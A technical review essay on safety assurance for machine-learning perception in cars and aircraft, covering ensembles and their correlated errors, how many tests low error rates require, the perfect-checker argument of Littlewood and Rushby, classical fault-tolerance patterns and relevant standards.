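In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) studied a system whose rule for resolving disagreements between networks depends on how many are working. With three, the majority decides. With two, the system skips the decision unless they agree. With one, that network decides alone. The system also reloads the networks one at a time from protected memory, which the researchers call rejuvenation, to remove damage from attacks or hardware faults.

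Three different networks trained on German road signs had error rates between 4% and 8%. In each pair, the more accurate network shared, on average, 44% of the less accurate network's errors. If the errors had been independent, it would have shared about 5%. At these rates, two undamaged networks are both wrong on about 2.8% of signs and disagree on at least 7%.

Wen and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate how reliable the system would be if its networks suffered damage over time:

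| Number of networks | Without regular reloading | With regular reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two networks do better than three because a skipped decision counts as a success in the model. If networks A and B are both wrong, they still form a majority after network C is added, so C never removes an error that they share. When A and B disagree, C can add an error by agreeing with the wrong one, but it also lets the system answer many more of these inputs. Two networks are therefore better where skipping a decision is safe, and three may be better where the system needs an answer.

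The exact percentages deserve caution. For undamaged networks, the paper gives a reliability of 98.9% with three networks and 97.7% with two, but by the same argument, three cannot be more reliable than two. The formula for three networks overstates their reliability because it multiplies one term by the error rate twice instead of once.

Wen and colleagues also simulated a car with three versions of the YOLOv5 object detector. They deliberately damaged the detectors, and a detector was compromised after eight seconds on average. Without regular reloading, the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs. When the system reloaded a detector every three seconds, the car did not crash. On one route, intervals of five, seven and nine seconds led to one, two and three crashes respectively, in five runs each.

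These results support reloading as a defence against damaged weights, but they provide little evidence about diversity, because the simulation did not include a car with a single reloaded detector. Reloading also does not change what a network has learned, so a classifier that misreads a snow-covered sign will misread it again. The fallback in the simulation was also weak, because the car kept the same speed and steering when the detectors disagreed.

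A designer can also arrange networks in levels. Two small networks answer when they agree, a larger one decides when they disagree, and the system abstains if the larger one is uncertain. This hierarchical ensemble saves computing time because the large network runs only occasionally, but it cannot correct an error on which the two small networks agree. In Doran and Reif's experiment, the fully connected and convolutional networks disagreed on 158 digits and agreed on a wrong answer for 19. A perfect network at the next level would raise the acceptance rate from 98.4% to 100%, but it would leave those 19 errors, so the residual error would remain at 0.19%.

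### Which differences between channels help

The evidence for using different architectures is weak. When Gottschalk and colleagues added a layer to one of two networks trained on the same letters, the correlation between them stayed at 0.71. Changing the weight initialization method made no difference either. Doran and Reif's fully connected and convolutional networks differed much more in architecture but still shared 25 of the better network's 42 errors. Two convolutional networks with different numeric precision shared 24 or 27 errors.

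Training the networks on different data reduces the correlation but raises their error rates. For letters, separate training sets lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58, while the average error rate rose from 8.8% to 10.4%. By the formula above, both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters in either case, so the lower correlation brought no benefit. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that both got wrong rose from about 22% to 26%. Doran and Reif split their training images between two networks and added the outputs, which gave 99.57% correct answers, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. Separate data may still be worthwhile if a project can collect a second full set instead of dividing the one it has.

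Designers can also train networks together and penalise shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation to below 0.3 this way, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty left the correlation near 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

Different views of the same object had a clearer effect. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks the same three-dimensional digits, with each network seeing them from a different angle. The average correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that read the same images of letters. The individual digit networks were much weaker, with accuracies between 70% and 82%, because some angles make a digit hard to read. Even so, all five were wrong on only about 3% of the digits, although independent errors would have given about 0.1%. The five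 letter networks, each about 91% accurate, were all wrong on about 4% of the letters. The two tasks differ, so these figures are not a strict comparison.

A system can use this if one correct channel is enough, as when a car brakes as soon as any detector reports a pedestrian. False alarms from all the detectors then add up. Five views of a computer-generated digit are also very different from a camera and a radar on a real car, and neither team tested that setup.

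The theoretical case is strongest for checks that use a different physical or mathematical principle. Darkness makes a camera image hard to interpret but hardly affects a radar, and a geometric test does not inherit gaps in a network's training data. The lidar check in Perception Simplex is also supported by a proof. However, there is much less experimental evidence for this kind of diversity than for pairs of networks. The principle also has to differ at the point where errors arise. The shape test for stop signs does not meet this condition when the camera image is bad, because the test and the network use the same image. If another neural network processes the radar signals, that network may also have gaps in its training data.

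The available evidence therefore favours a second sensor with a simple check over a second network on the same images. A designer can test this choice by collecting the active network's errors and counting how many the second channel flags. The second channel's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that count, because in the radar example it was the same whether two or ten obstacles got past both channels.

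## Whether partial checks reduce the testing needed

Serban writes that partial verification and small forms of heterogeneous redundancy have the effect of "easing the requirements on testing scenarios". He gives no argument for this, but the reasoning is probably as follows:

1. The checker catches a known class of the model's errors.
2. Engineers can show separately how reliably it catches them.
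3. The checker's misses are independent of the model's errors.
4. Therefore, engineers can test the model less than they would have to without the checker.

"Testing scenarios" could mean the range of situations that tests must cover or the number of trials. A check can narrow the range. If a drone's software rejects every "bird" label above 30,000 feet, testers don't have to measure how well the classifier recognises birds above that altitude, only what the drone does after the rejection.

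This saving applies only to the errors that the check covers. Suppose a detector makes one error per 1,000 images, with missed obstacles making up 60% of the errors and wrong labels 40%. If a lidar check catches every missed obstacle, wrong labels still occur in four of every 10,000 images, and the tests for them have to be as long as before.

### How many trials a low error rate requires

A model that is wrong with probability p on each input gets n independent inputs in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, engineers need enough error-free trials that a model with error rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

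(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a model's error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If the model makes a single error during the longer test, the test needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. It would get through 3 million trials without an error only 22% of the time if its true error rate were one in 2 million, and 74% of the time if the rate were one in 10 million.

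In 2019, about one person died on German roads for every 250 million kilometres driven. Showing that a self-driving car has a lower rate would take about 750 million kilometres without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need 17 years to drive that far. If the developer retrains the model during that time, the kilometres already driven are evidence only about the old version.

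In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider random testing feasible down to a failure rate of about one in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 trials. The test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and the engineers need a reliable way to tell a correct output from a wrong one. For a road camera, they would need a representative sample of the roads and weather the car will encounter, with a correct label for every image.

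### What a confidence threshold saves

If the target is at most one wrong label per million accepted labels, engineers need 3 million accepted labels, all of them correct, whatever the threshold is. They have to collect 3.3 million images if the system accepts 90% of its outputs, and 12 million if it accepts 25%.

If the target limits the residual error instead, 3 million images are enough, because a rejected output cannot be an accepted error. At an acceptance rate of 90%, only the 2.7 million accepted images need labels, so the threshold reduces labelling by a tenth.

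A threshold mainly makes the test easier to pass, without making it shorter. A classifier that is wrong on one image in 100,000 would make about 30 errors in 3 million images and fail. If a threshold removes 99% of those errors, the residual error rate falls to one in 10 million, and the system has a 74% chance of passing.

The same is true of any other checker if engineers test it and the model as a single unit. To reduce the number of trials, they have to test the two separately and combine the results.

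### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a car brakes if either of two channels detects an obstacle, and each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Engineers can test each channel separately with about 3,700 obstacles. A single channel would need 3,000 for 95% confidence, but each result needs 97.5% confidence for both to hold with 95%. The two tests take about 7,400 trials in total, instead of the 3 million needed to test the channels together.

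If the misses are correlated, however, the earlier formula p² + ρ · p · (1 − p) applies instead. For p = one in 1,000, it gives:

| Correlation | Obstacles that both channels miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

Experimenters measured a correlation of about 0.6 for diverse pairs of small image networks. At that correlation, both channels miss the same obstacle about 6 times in 10,000, which is 600 times the rate given by multiplying their individual miss rates. The second channel catches only 40% of the obstacles that the first one misses.

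Engineers could try to show that the correlation is low enough, but this takes nearly as much data as testing both channels together. A correlation measured in n trials has a statistical error of about 1/√n. Showing that it is below 0.001, which would still allow twice as many joint misses as independent channels would have, takes about 2.7 million trials. In a test with 3,000 obstacles, each channel would miss about three, and even with a correlation of 0.1, the two channels could easily miss entirely different obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent.

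Without assuming that the channels fail independently, separate tests show only that both fail on the same obstacle at most once in 1,000 obstacles, the failure rate of each channel. The real rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Rushby find ample evidence that diverse channels improve reliability on average, and they know of no critical failure in Airbus flight controls where the design used diversity. But there is very little evidence of how much diversity improves any particular system. Diversity can be a good reason to add a second channel, but it doesn't tell engineers how much they can reduce testing.

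### Finding enough errors to test the checker

Engineers can avoid assuming that the model and checker fail independently by measuring the checker's detection coverage c on the model's own errors. The residual error rate is then exactly ε · (1 − c), because c already reflects any inputs that are hard for both. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000 and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the residual error rate is one in a million.

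The difficulty is in measuring c. Showing that the checker misses at most one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 wrong outputs, and the checker has to flag them all. The model produces only one wrong output per 1,000 inputs, so collecting them takes 3 million inputs. In general, the number of inputs is

3 / (1 − c) · 1 / ε = 3 / (ε · (1 − c)) = 3 / residual error

Testing the checker separately takes as many inputs as testing the model and the checker as a single unit, and a better model doesn't change that number. If the model is wrong on only one input in 10,000, the checker can be allowed to miss one error in 100, so 300 wrong outputs are enough to test it, but collecting them still takes 3 million inputs. People also have to label every accepted output, because without labels nobody can tell missed errors from correct outputs.

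The false-alarm rate takes much less testing to measure than the coverage, since almost every output is correct. About 3,000 correct outputs without an alarm show that the rate is below one in 1,000. A project team can therefore know the false-alarm rate precisely while having only a rough estimate of the coverage.

#### Artificial errors

Engineers can also create the errors themselves, as Bansal and colleagues did when they deleted a network's detections to test their lidar checker. Deleting 3,000 detections takes little time, but the result applies to real errors only if the checker catches those as well as it catches the artificial ones.

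Random deletion mostly removes obstacles that the network found easily, which may also be easy for the lidar to detect. Suppose the checker catches 99.9% of deleted obstacles, but 10% of the network's misses on the road happen in heavy rain, where the checker catches only half of them. The checker then misses about 5% of the network's real errors, or 51 times the rate measured in the test.

Engineers can collect real errors faster by testing in difficult conditions. If the network is wrong on one image in 20 in heavy rain, collecting 3,000 errors takes only about 60,000 images. But these errors only measure the checker's coverage in rain, and errors on dry roads may have different causes. Engineers then need to test the other conditions separately and know what share of the network's errors occurs in each condition.

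#### Proof

A proof can show that a checker catches every error of a certain class, so engineers don't have to collect such errors to measure what share it catches. The slope calculation in Perception Simplex is an example. The guarantee holds only if the proof's conditions are met on the road and the program carries out the algorithm correctly, and tests can still reveal problems with either.

### A checker that may be perfect

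Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine a tested channel with one that engineers have good reason to believe has no faults. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

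For the simple system, they do not ask how often it fails but how likely it is to have any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because B always works.
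2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does.
3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B either has a fault or does not, and this is the same for every demand. Knowing it does not help anyone predict whether A will fail on a particular demand.
5. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore the product of the two probabilities:

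P(system fails) ≤ pA · pB

Step 4 does not work for two channels that both sometimes fail, because inputs that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

#### Faults common to both channels

The product is valid if the assessor knows pA and pB, but in practice the assessor has only estimates, and doubts about one channel can extend to the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. In a follow-up in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) distinguish this dependence between beliefs from dependence between failures, which is the only kind the simple product deals with.

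Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults that affect both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · PA · PB

PA and PB are the assessor's estimates when there is no common fault. In the paper's example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100, which gives a result of about 2 in 100,000.

Demonstrating a failure probability of 2 in 100,000 directly would take about 150,000 failure-free trials, whereas demonstrating 1 in 1,000 for channel A takes about 3,000. The checker thus reduces the number of trials by a factor of about 50, which supports Serban's claim. But engineers must also justify 99% confidence that the checker has no critical fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest doing this with a very simple design, formal verification and failure-free tests. They concede that nobody yet had experience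 in assigning such a probability.

The method does not reach one in a million with these figures. Even if PA and PB were both one in 10,000, the result would be just above C, which is one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no lower probability than this for common faults. Littlewood and Rushby think a smaller C may be plausible in some cases, but engineers would have to argue for it from the design, since a test of 3,000 trials cannot show it.

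They also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which they sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is below one in 10,000 can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This method needs no separate value for C. However, it does not limit how often the system fails if the remaining 15% doubt is justified.

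#### Which checkers qualify

A single failure in testing refutes the claim that a checker is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. The claim therefore fails for a radar that misses 10% of obstacles, for any second neural network, and for SPROUT's adjudicator, which is a trained classifier that makes errors of its own. It could hold for a lidar check, but only for the obstacles and conditions that the check's proof covers.

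Bloomfield and Rushby apply the result to AI systems under the same restriction. The checking component, which they call the guard, must not use machine learning, even if it checks a perception task. This requirement is easier to meet for detecting obstacles than for recognising pedestrians.

They also point out that prior confidence in a component reduces the testing it needs. Suppose a program either has no fault or fails once in 1,000 runs, and the assessor wants to be 99% sure it has no fault. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 4,600 failure-free runs, while one who starts out 90% sure needs about 2,400. An assessor can justify such initial confidence in a short, verified program but not in a neural network, because its developers expect it to make errors.

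In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and that engineers need to reverse that shift. The arithmetic above supports them where a simple guard is possible, because the model then has to meet only a modest error-rate target, which engineers can test. Without such a guard, the model still has to meet the full target.

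### A correct checker with the wrong rule

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and a monitor had detected this. Its designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data bus and triggered an automatic reset.

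Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so it had not failed. A proof that the program met its specification would have succeeded, and the displays would still have gone blank. Whether a rule correctly identifies a danger varies from one situation to another, so they treat its correctness as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

Engineers can prove that a lidar program finds every upright surface under certain conditions. But they need data from real roads and weather to know how often a car meets a dangerous obstacle outside those conditions. Collecting that data brings back some of the testing that the proof was supposed to replace.

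Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe enough, because software can meet all its detailed requirements while the aircraft is in danger. In the 2005 fuel emergency that ended in Amsterdam, for example, an independent component monitored for low fuel levels, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm early in the flight and would probably cause few false alarms.

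False alarms need a separate assessment because they can cause failures that the system would not otherwise have had. If such a failure is serious, Littlewood and Rushby ask for strong evidence that the monitor has no fault that could cause false alarms, such as a probability of only one in a million that it has one. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, a probability of about one in 1,000 may be enough. Neither figure applies to a checker that is known to raise false alarms regularly, so engineers have to measure how often it does so and how much harm the fallback causes.

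### What safety standards accept

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split a D requirement between two elements, for example by developing both to level B, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. They must analyse what could make both fail together, and duplicate hardware or software is generally not independent enough. The combined elements must still be tested to level D.

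Engineers can also assign the whole D requirement to one element and develop the other to ordinary quality standards. This would suit a neural network with a conventional checker, but the checker would then have to meet the requirement alone. A lidar check that detects only stationary obstacles could meet a requirement about stationary obstacles, but not one about avoiding all collisions.

Aviation guidelines allow a similar division. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an aircraft system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a complex channel that performs the system's function and is assured only to Level C, and a simple monitor assured to Level A. Bloomfield and Rushby write that ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses guards that operate during flight.

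Standards bodies and regulators are still working out how to apply such rules to machine learning. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal provisions in November 2025.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set requirements. A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The projects for Parts 1 and 2 began in May 2024, and the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.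 The proposal for Part 2 includes guidance on using conventional safety functions to make a system with AI safe. Under Littlewood and Rushby's argument, this arrangement reduces the number of tests needed the most.

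## Comparison with classical fault-tolerance patterns

Long before machine learning, engineers had designs for dependable systems made from parts that sometimes fail. *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, 2010) describes 15 of these designs in a common format, with their costs and formulas for the gain in safety. Each design relies on an assumption about how components fail, and a learned model violates most of these assumptions.

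### Copies and versions that vote

In *triple modular redundancy*, three identical channels do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them return. If each channel is right with probability R and the channels fail independently, the majority is right with probability

3R² − 2R³

Triple redundancy with voting raises reliability from R = 0.99 to 0.9997, removing about 97% of failures, if the failures come from random hardware faults. Identical copies of a sign classifier share their errors, so if one copy misreads 1% of signs, the vote does too. Armoush considers this weakness against design faults the main drawback of the pattern. Triple redundancy can still protect the computers that run a model, for example against flipped bits, but it triples the hardware. The range limits that Geissler and colleagues tested catch nearly all harmful flips without extra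 computers.

*N-version programming* replaces the copies with different programs. Separate teams write the programs from one specification, and a voter again picks the majority result. For three versions, Armoush uses the formula above, which assumes independent failures.

Learned models have no precise specification, so the training images and their labels take its place. If the images contain no snow-covered signs, every version trained on them has the same gap. Different models' errors also overlap in practice. Khokhar and colleagues measured how often a decision tree and a logistic regression, two very different kinds of classifier, were wrong about the same input. With a confidence threshold of 0.8 on each, both were wrong on about 6% of inputs, averaged over three datasets. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 1%.

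Armoush cites an estimate that each additional hand-written version of a program costs 75% to 80% as much as a single one. Training another network on existing data usually takes far less labour, but it is hard to make the networks independent.

A designer can also require all channels to agree, rather than a majority. According to Armoush, this gives the greatest safety but reduces reliability. With learned models, this rule is a form of partial rejection, because the system gives no answer whenever the channels disagree.

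### Recovery blocks and the missing acceptance test

*Recovery blocks* run one version at a time:

1. Save the current state of the system.
2. Run the primary version.
3. Apply an acceptance test to its output. If the output passes, use it.
4. If it fails, restore the saved state and run the next version, followed by the same test.
5. If no version passes, report a failure so that the system can enter a safe state.

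Switching to a backup program when the primary version's result fails a check works well if a program can easily recognise a correct result. To test whether a list is in order, for example, a program only compares each item with the one before it. No such test exists for a road-sign label. In the lecture slides *Towards using ML in critical applications*, Pataricza suggests two substitute checks for when the primary version is a learned model. One checks the model's explanation, and the other checks whether the input resembles the training data. If either check fails, a traditional program takes over. Both checks are indirect, and a model can still misread a familiar sign. There may also be no traditional program that can do the job.

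An alternate can replace outputs that the test rejects, but it cannot correct errors that the test accepts. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of signs, and that the test rejects 90% of wrong labels and 1% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 signs, the system then accepts 100 wrong labels and rejects 1,890 outputs. By Armoush's formulas, adding a second classifier that is just as accurate on those 1,890 signs reduces the rejections to about 36 and raises the number of accepted errors to about 102.

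But the signs that the first classifier failed on are probably harder than average. If the second classifier is wrong on 30% of them, it adds about 57 accepted errors instead of two. Designers therefore need to test an alternate on the inputs that the primary version fails on. Armoush's formulas don't account for this added difficulty because they assume that all versions fail independently and equally often.

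### Monitors, watchdogs and a simple controller in reserve

In the *monitor-actuator* pattern, one channel controls a machine and a separate channel measures, with its own sensors, whether the machine follows its commands. If it does not, the monitor shuts the controlling channel down. Armoush calculates the share of unsafe failures that this removes as

reliability of the monitor · detection coverage

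A monitor that works 99.9% of the time and covers 90% of failures removes 89.9% of them. It does not improve reliability, because a channel that has been shut down does not perform its function. The pattern therefore needs a safe state. The monitor also needs its own regular tests, as does the spare in N-self-checking programming.

The monitor only checks whether the machine follows its command, so it cannot detect a wrong command. If the classifier misreads a 30 sign as "80", the commanded speed is 80 km/h, and the monitor detects no fault when the car drives at that speed. Armoush's *sanity check* pattern, a cheaper monitor with coarser sensors and a wide tolerance, has the same limitation. To catch the misread sign, the monitor needs a speed limit from another source, such as a map.

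A *watchdog* is simpler still. It restarts the program or shuts it down if the program's regular signal comes too late or out of order. A program can get stuck in a loop that keeps sending the signal, so some watchdogs also require particular data in a fixed sequence. This approach assumes that failures cause silence or delay. A typical image classifier does the same number of calculations for every image, so it takes as long to output a wrong "80" as a correct one. Myllyaho and colleagues proposed also monitoring processor use and other resources, which might reveal a malfunctioning computer but does not directly indicate whether a label is correct.

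The *Simplex* design has a complex controller for normal operation, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a car might travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), check the rule every 0.1 seconds and brake at 6 m/s². In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car covers 2.0 m in that time and needs another 34.3 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle is closer than about 36.4 m, the simple controller must take over immediately.

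This calculation does not depend on the quality of the complex controller, so Simplex suits learned controllers very well. It requires an accurate estimate of the system's state, including the distance to the obstacle. If a neural network supplies that distance and misses the obstacle, the rule never triggers. Perception Simplex avoids this by getting the distance from a lidar instead.

The closest pattern to Simplex in Armoush's catalogue, which has no entry by that name, is the *safety executive*. In this pattern, a central component responds to a watchdog's alarm by shutting the system down in the right order or starting a separate fail-safe channel. The share of failures it handles is the detection coverage multiplied by the reliabilities of the executive and the fail-safe channel. With 90% coverage, a perfect executive and a fail-safe channel that works 90% of the time, it handles 81%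 of failures. The same multiplication applies to any system that rejects outputs.

### The patterns side by side

| Design | What it checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Need for a fallback | Running cost | What engineers must test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Agreement of three identical channels | Random hardware faults in one channel | All of the model's own errors | Only if no two channels agree | Three times the hardware | The voter, and faults common to all channels |
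| N-version programming | Agreement of different versions | Errors that only a minority makes | Errors that the versions share | When there is no majority | One run per version | How often versions are wrong together |
| Recovery blocks | Each output, against an acceptance test | Errors that the test detects | Errors that pass the test | When every alternate fails | Usually one run, at worst all of them | The test, and the alternates on hard inputs |
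| Monitor-actuator | Whether the machine follows its command | Faults between command and movement | Wrong commands | Always, in the form of a safe state | A simple channel and extra sensors | The monitor's coverage and self-tests |
| Watchdog | Timing and order of signals | Crashes and delays | Wrong outputs that arrive on time | A restart or a safe state | Almost none | Time limits on the actual hardware |
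| Simplex | Whether the simple controller can still keep the system safe | Dangerous commands, whatever their cause | Dangers missing from the measured state | Built in, as the simple controller | A second, simple controller | The simple controller, the switching rule and the sensors |
| Threshold rejection | The model's confidence score | Errors with low scores | Confident errors | For every rejection | Almost none | Error rates near the threshold |
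| Sanity checks | Coarse facts and limits | Implausible outputs | Plausible errors | For every rejection | Very low | Whether the facts always hold |
| Partial fault detection | One class of error | Most or all errors of that class | All other classes | For every rejection | A second algorithm, often a second sensor | Coverage on the model's real errors |
| Partial N-self-checking | Some properties, in some or all channels | Errors in those properties | Errors in other properties, and shared errors | Partly built in, as the spare | A spare that runs all the time | Shared errors, the spare and the switch |

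Partial rejection and partial checking depend more on a fallback than voting does, because a threshold or a sanity check only withdraws an answer, whereas three versions that disagree usually still produce a majority. These measures need few resources to run, so a designer can add them to one of the classical patterns, for example as the acceptance test in a recovery block.

### Several patterns around the same classifiers

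Khokhar and colleagues built seven of their nine designs for classifiers that can reject outputs: an input check, a confidence threshold, a combination of the two, recovery blocks, voting, weighted voting and *stacking*, in which another classifier learns how to combine the results. They left out watchdogs because suitable time limits depend on the hardware, and self-checking classifiers because common machine-learning libraries lack the built-in confidence measures such classifiers need.

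The researchers used three tabular datasets, covering network attacks, software errors, and air and oil leaks in metro equipment. Five kinds of classifier labeled each record as normal or anomalous. To simulate unfamiliar inputs, the researchers removed some anomalies from the training data but kept them in the test data. In the network dataset, these anomalies were two password-guessing attacks and an infiltration. Unfamiliar records made up 20% of the test data for the network, 12% for the metro and 8% for the software errors.

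The input check was itself a classifier, of a different kind from the one it protected. On the network data, the results per 1,000 records were:

| Classifier and check | Errors without a check | Errors accepted | Outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 0.8 threshold | 123 | 123 | 0 | – |
| Decision tree, input check | 123 | 26 | 222 | 44% |
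| Logistic regression, 0.8 threshold | 245 | 17 | 621 | 37% |
| Logistic regression, input check | 245 | 193 | 222 | 23% |
| Logistic regression, both | 245 | 15 | 723 | 32% |

The threshold had no effect on the decision tree, because the tree gave every answer a probability of 1. The input check removed nearly four fifths of the tree's errors, but it also rejected about 124 correct answers per 1,000 records.

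For logistic regression, the threshold removed far more errors than the input check. The input check rejected the same 222 records for both classifiers because it does not use the classifier's output. Most of logistic regression's errors were on records the check accepted. The system in the bottom row has the fewest accepted errors, but it answers only 277 times, and 5.4% of those answers are wrong. The decision tree with an input check answers 778 times and is wrong in 3.3% of cases.

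The input check did best on the metro data, where it reduced the decision tree's error rate from 12.6% to almost zero and rejected hardly any correct outputs. On the software errors, it reduced the error rate from 6.3% to 2.1%, with a 6.6% rejection rate.

These results depend heavily on the share of unfamiliar records. In the metro test, the input check rejected every unfamiliar record and very few others, so nearly all the tree's errors must have involved the kind of leak that was missing from its training. In the network test, it rejected 83% of unfamiliar records and, by subtraction, about 7% of familiar ones. If one record in 1,000 were unfamiliar instead of one in five, almost all the rejected records would be familiar.

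The article also does not specify what examples the input checks were trained on. Both methods it used, Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis, normally need labelled examples of what to reject. If these included the anomalies that the classifier had not seen, a completely new attack would be harder to detect than the results suggest.

#### Recovery blocks, voting and stacking

The recovery block for tabular data ran four classifiers in sequence, each with its own check. The strictest came first, since the others run only when it rejects its output. A second version added a fifth stage, a decision tree with only the 0.8 threshold, which never rejected anything. The difference is clearest in the share of unfamiliar records that each design rejected:

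| Design | Network attacks | Software errors | Metro leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| Recovery block, four stages | 73% | 48% | 98% |
| Recovery block, five stages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A recovery block accepts any output that one of its stages accepts, so it is only as strict as its most lenient stage. In the five-stage chain, a lenient final stage cancelled the effect of the four stricter stages before it. Khokhar and colleagues recommend recovery blocks where the highest accuracy is the priority. This advice needs care in a safety-critical system, because the chain that accepts more correct outputs also accepts outputs that earlier stages had good reason to reject.

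Voting left the fewest errors overall on both tabular and image data, but produced fewer correct answers. Weighted voting, which gives more influence to classifiers that are rarely wrong, also rejected many errors but lost more correct answers.

Stacking was the only design that produced more correct answers than the classifier alone, and it was almost perfect on the metro data. The combining classifier had learned that a record the others reject is probably an anomaly, so it labelled such records "anomaly" instead of rejecting them. But every unfamiliar record in these tests was an anomaly, because the researchers had created them by holding back anomalies. If a harmless change, such as a software update, altered normal network traffic, the same system could raise false alarms. The method also requires a yes-or-no task, because knowing that a road sign is unfamiliar, for example, is not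 enough to identify which of 50 signs it is.

#### The image results

The image experiments used photographs of flowers, faces and food. Unfamiliar images were created by rotating the photographs by 90 degrees, changing their colours, adding noise, using generative networks, and calculating small changes designed to cause errors.

Here the threshold did much better than the input check. For the network DenseNet, averaged over the three collections, the threshold left errors on 5.1% of images and rejected 32.7%, while the input check left errors on 18.1% and rejected 3.2%. On the flowers, only about 30% of the threshold's rejections were of wrong outputs. The combined check removed almost 90% of the errors that another network, VGG11, made on faces. Stacking did poorly, and a recovery block with a lenient last stage behaved much like DenseNet alone.

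The figures for the input check on images are inconsistent. According to one table, the check rejected at least 83% of the unfamiliar images in every collection. Unfamiliar images made up 20% of the test images, so the check should have rejected at least 16.6% of all images, about five times the reported 3.2%. Until someone resolves this, the image results are weak evidence about input checks.

None of the experiments compared the designs at equal rejection rates, so they do not establish a general ranking. A threshold that rejects 62% of outputs ought to catch more errors than a check that rejects 22%. A designer could compare the designs more fairly by adjusting each check to reject the same share of outputs, such as 10%, and then counting the remaining errors.

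### Choosing among Serban's three directions

Besides partial rejection, Serban proposes delegating safety to a separate executor that keeps the system within a protective envelope, or using only a fully verifiable model.

*Delegation* is the better choice when engineers can describe the danger in terms that the executor can measure without the model, and when the executor always has a safe action available. Simplex meets these conditions if the learned part is the controller and the sensors are conventional. Developers can then replace the model every week without repeating the safety assessment, as long as the executor stays the same. However, the executor has to meet the full safety requirement alone, and a cautious envelope makes it intervene more often. Delegation fails for dangers that only the model can recognise, such as breaking a temporary speed limit posted at roadworks but not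 shown on any map.

*A fully verifiable model* is the better choice when the task has few inputs with clear meanings, when a simple method does nearly as well, or when the system must always have an answer. The original ACAS Xu tables are close to fully verifiable because engineers can look up every listed instruction. A verifiable model is more valuable when the system can rely less on rejections, as in an aircraft in flight, which has to keep working after a fault. Pataricza's slides call such systems *fail-operational*.

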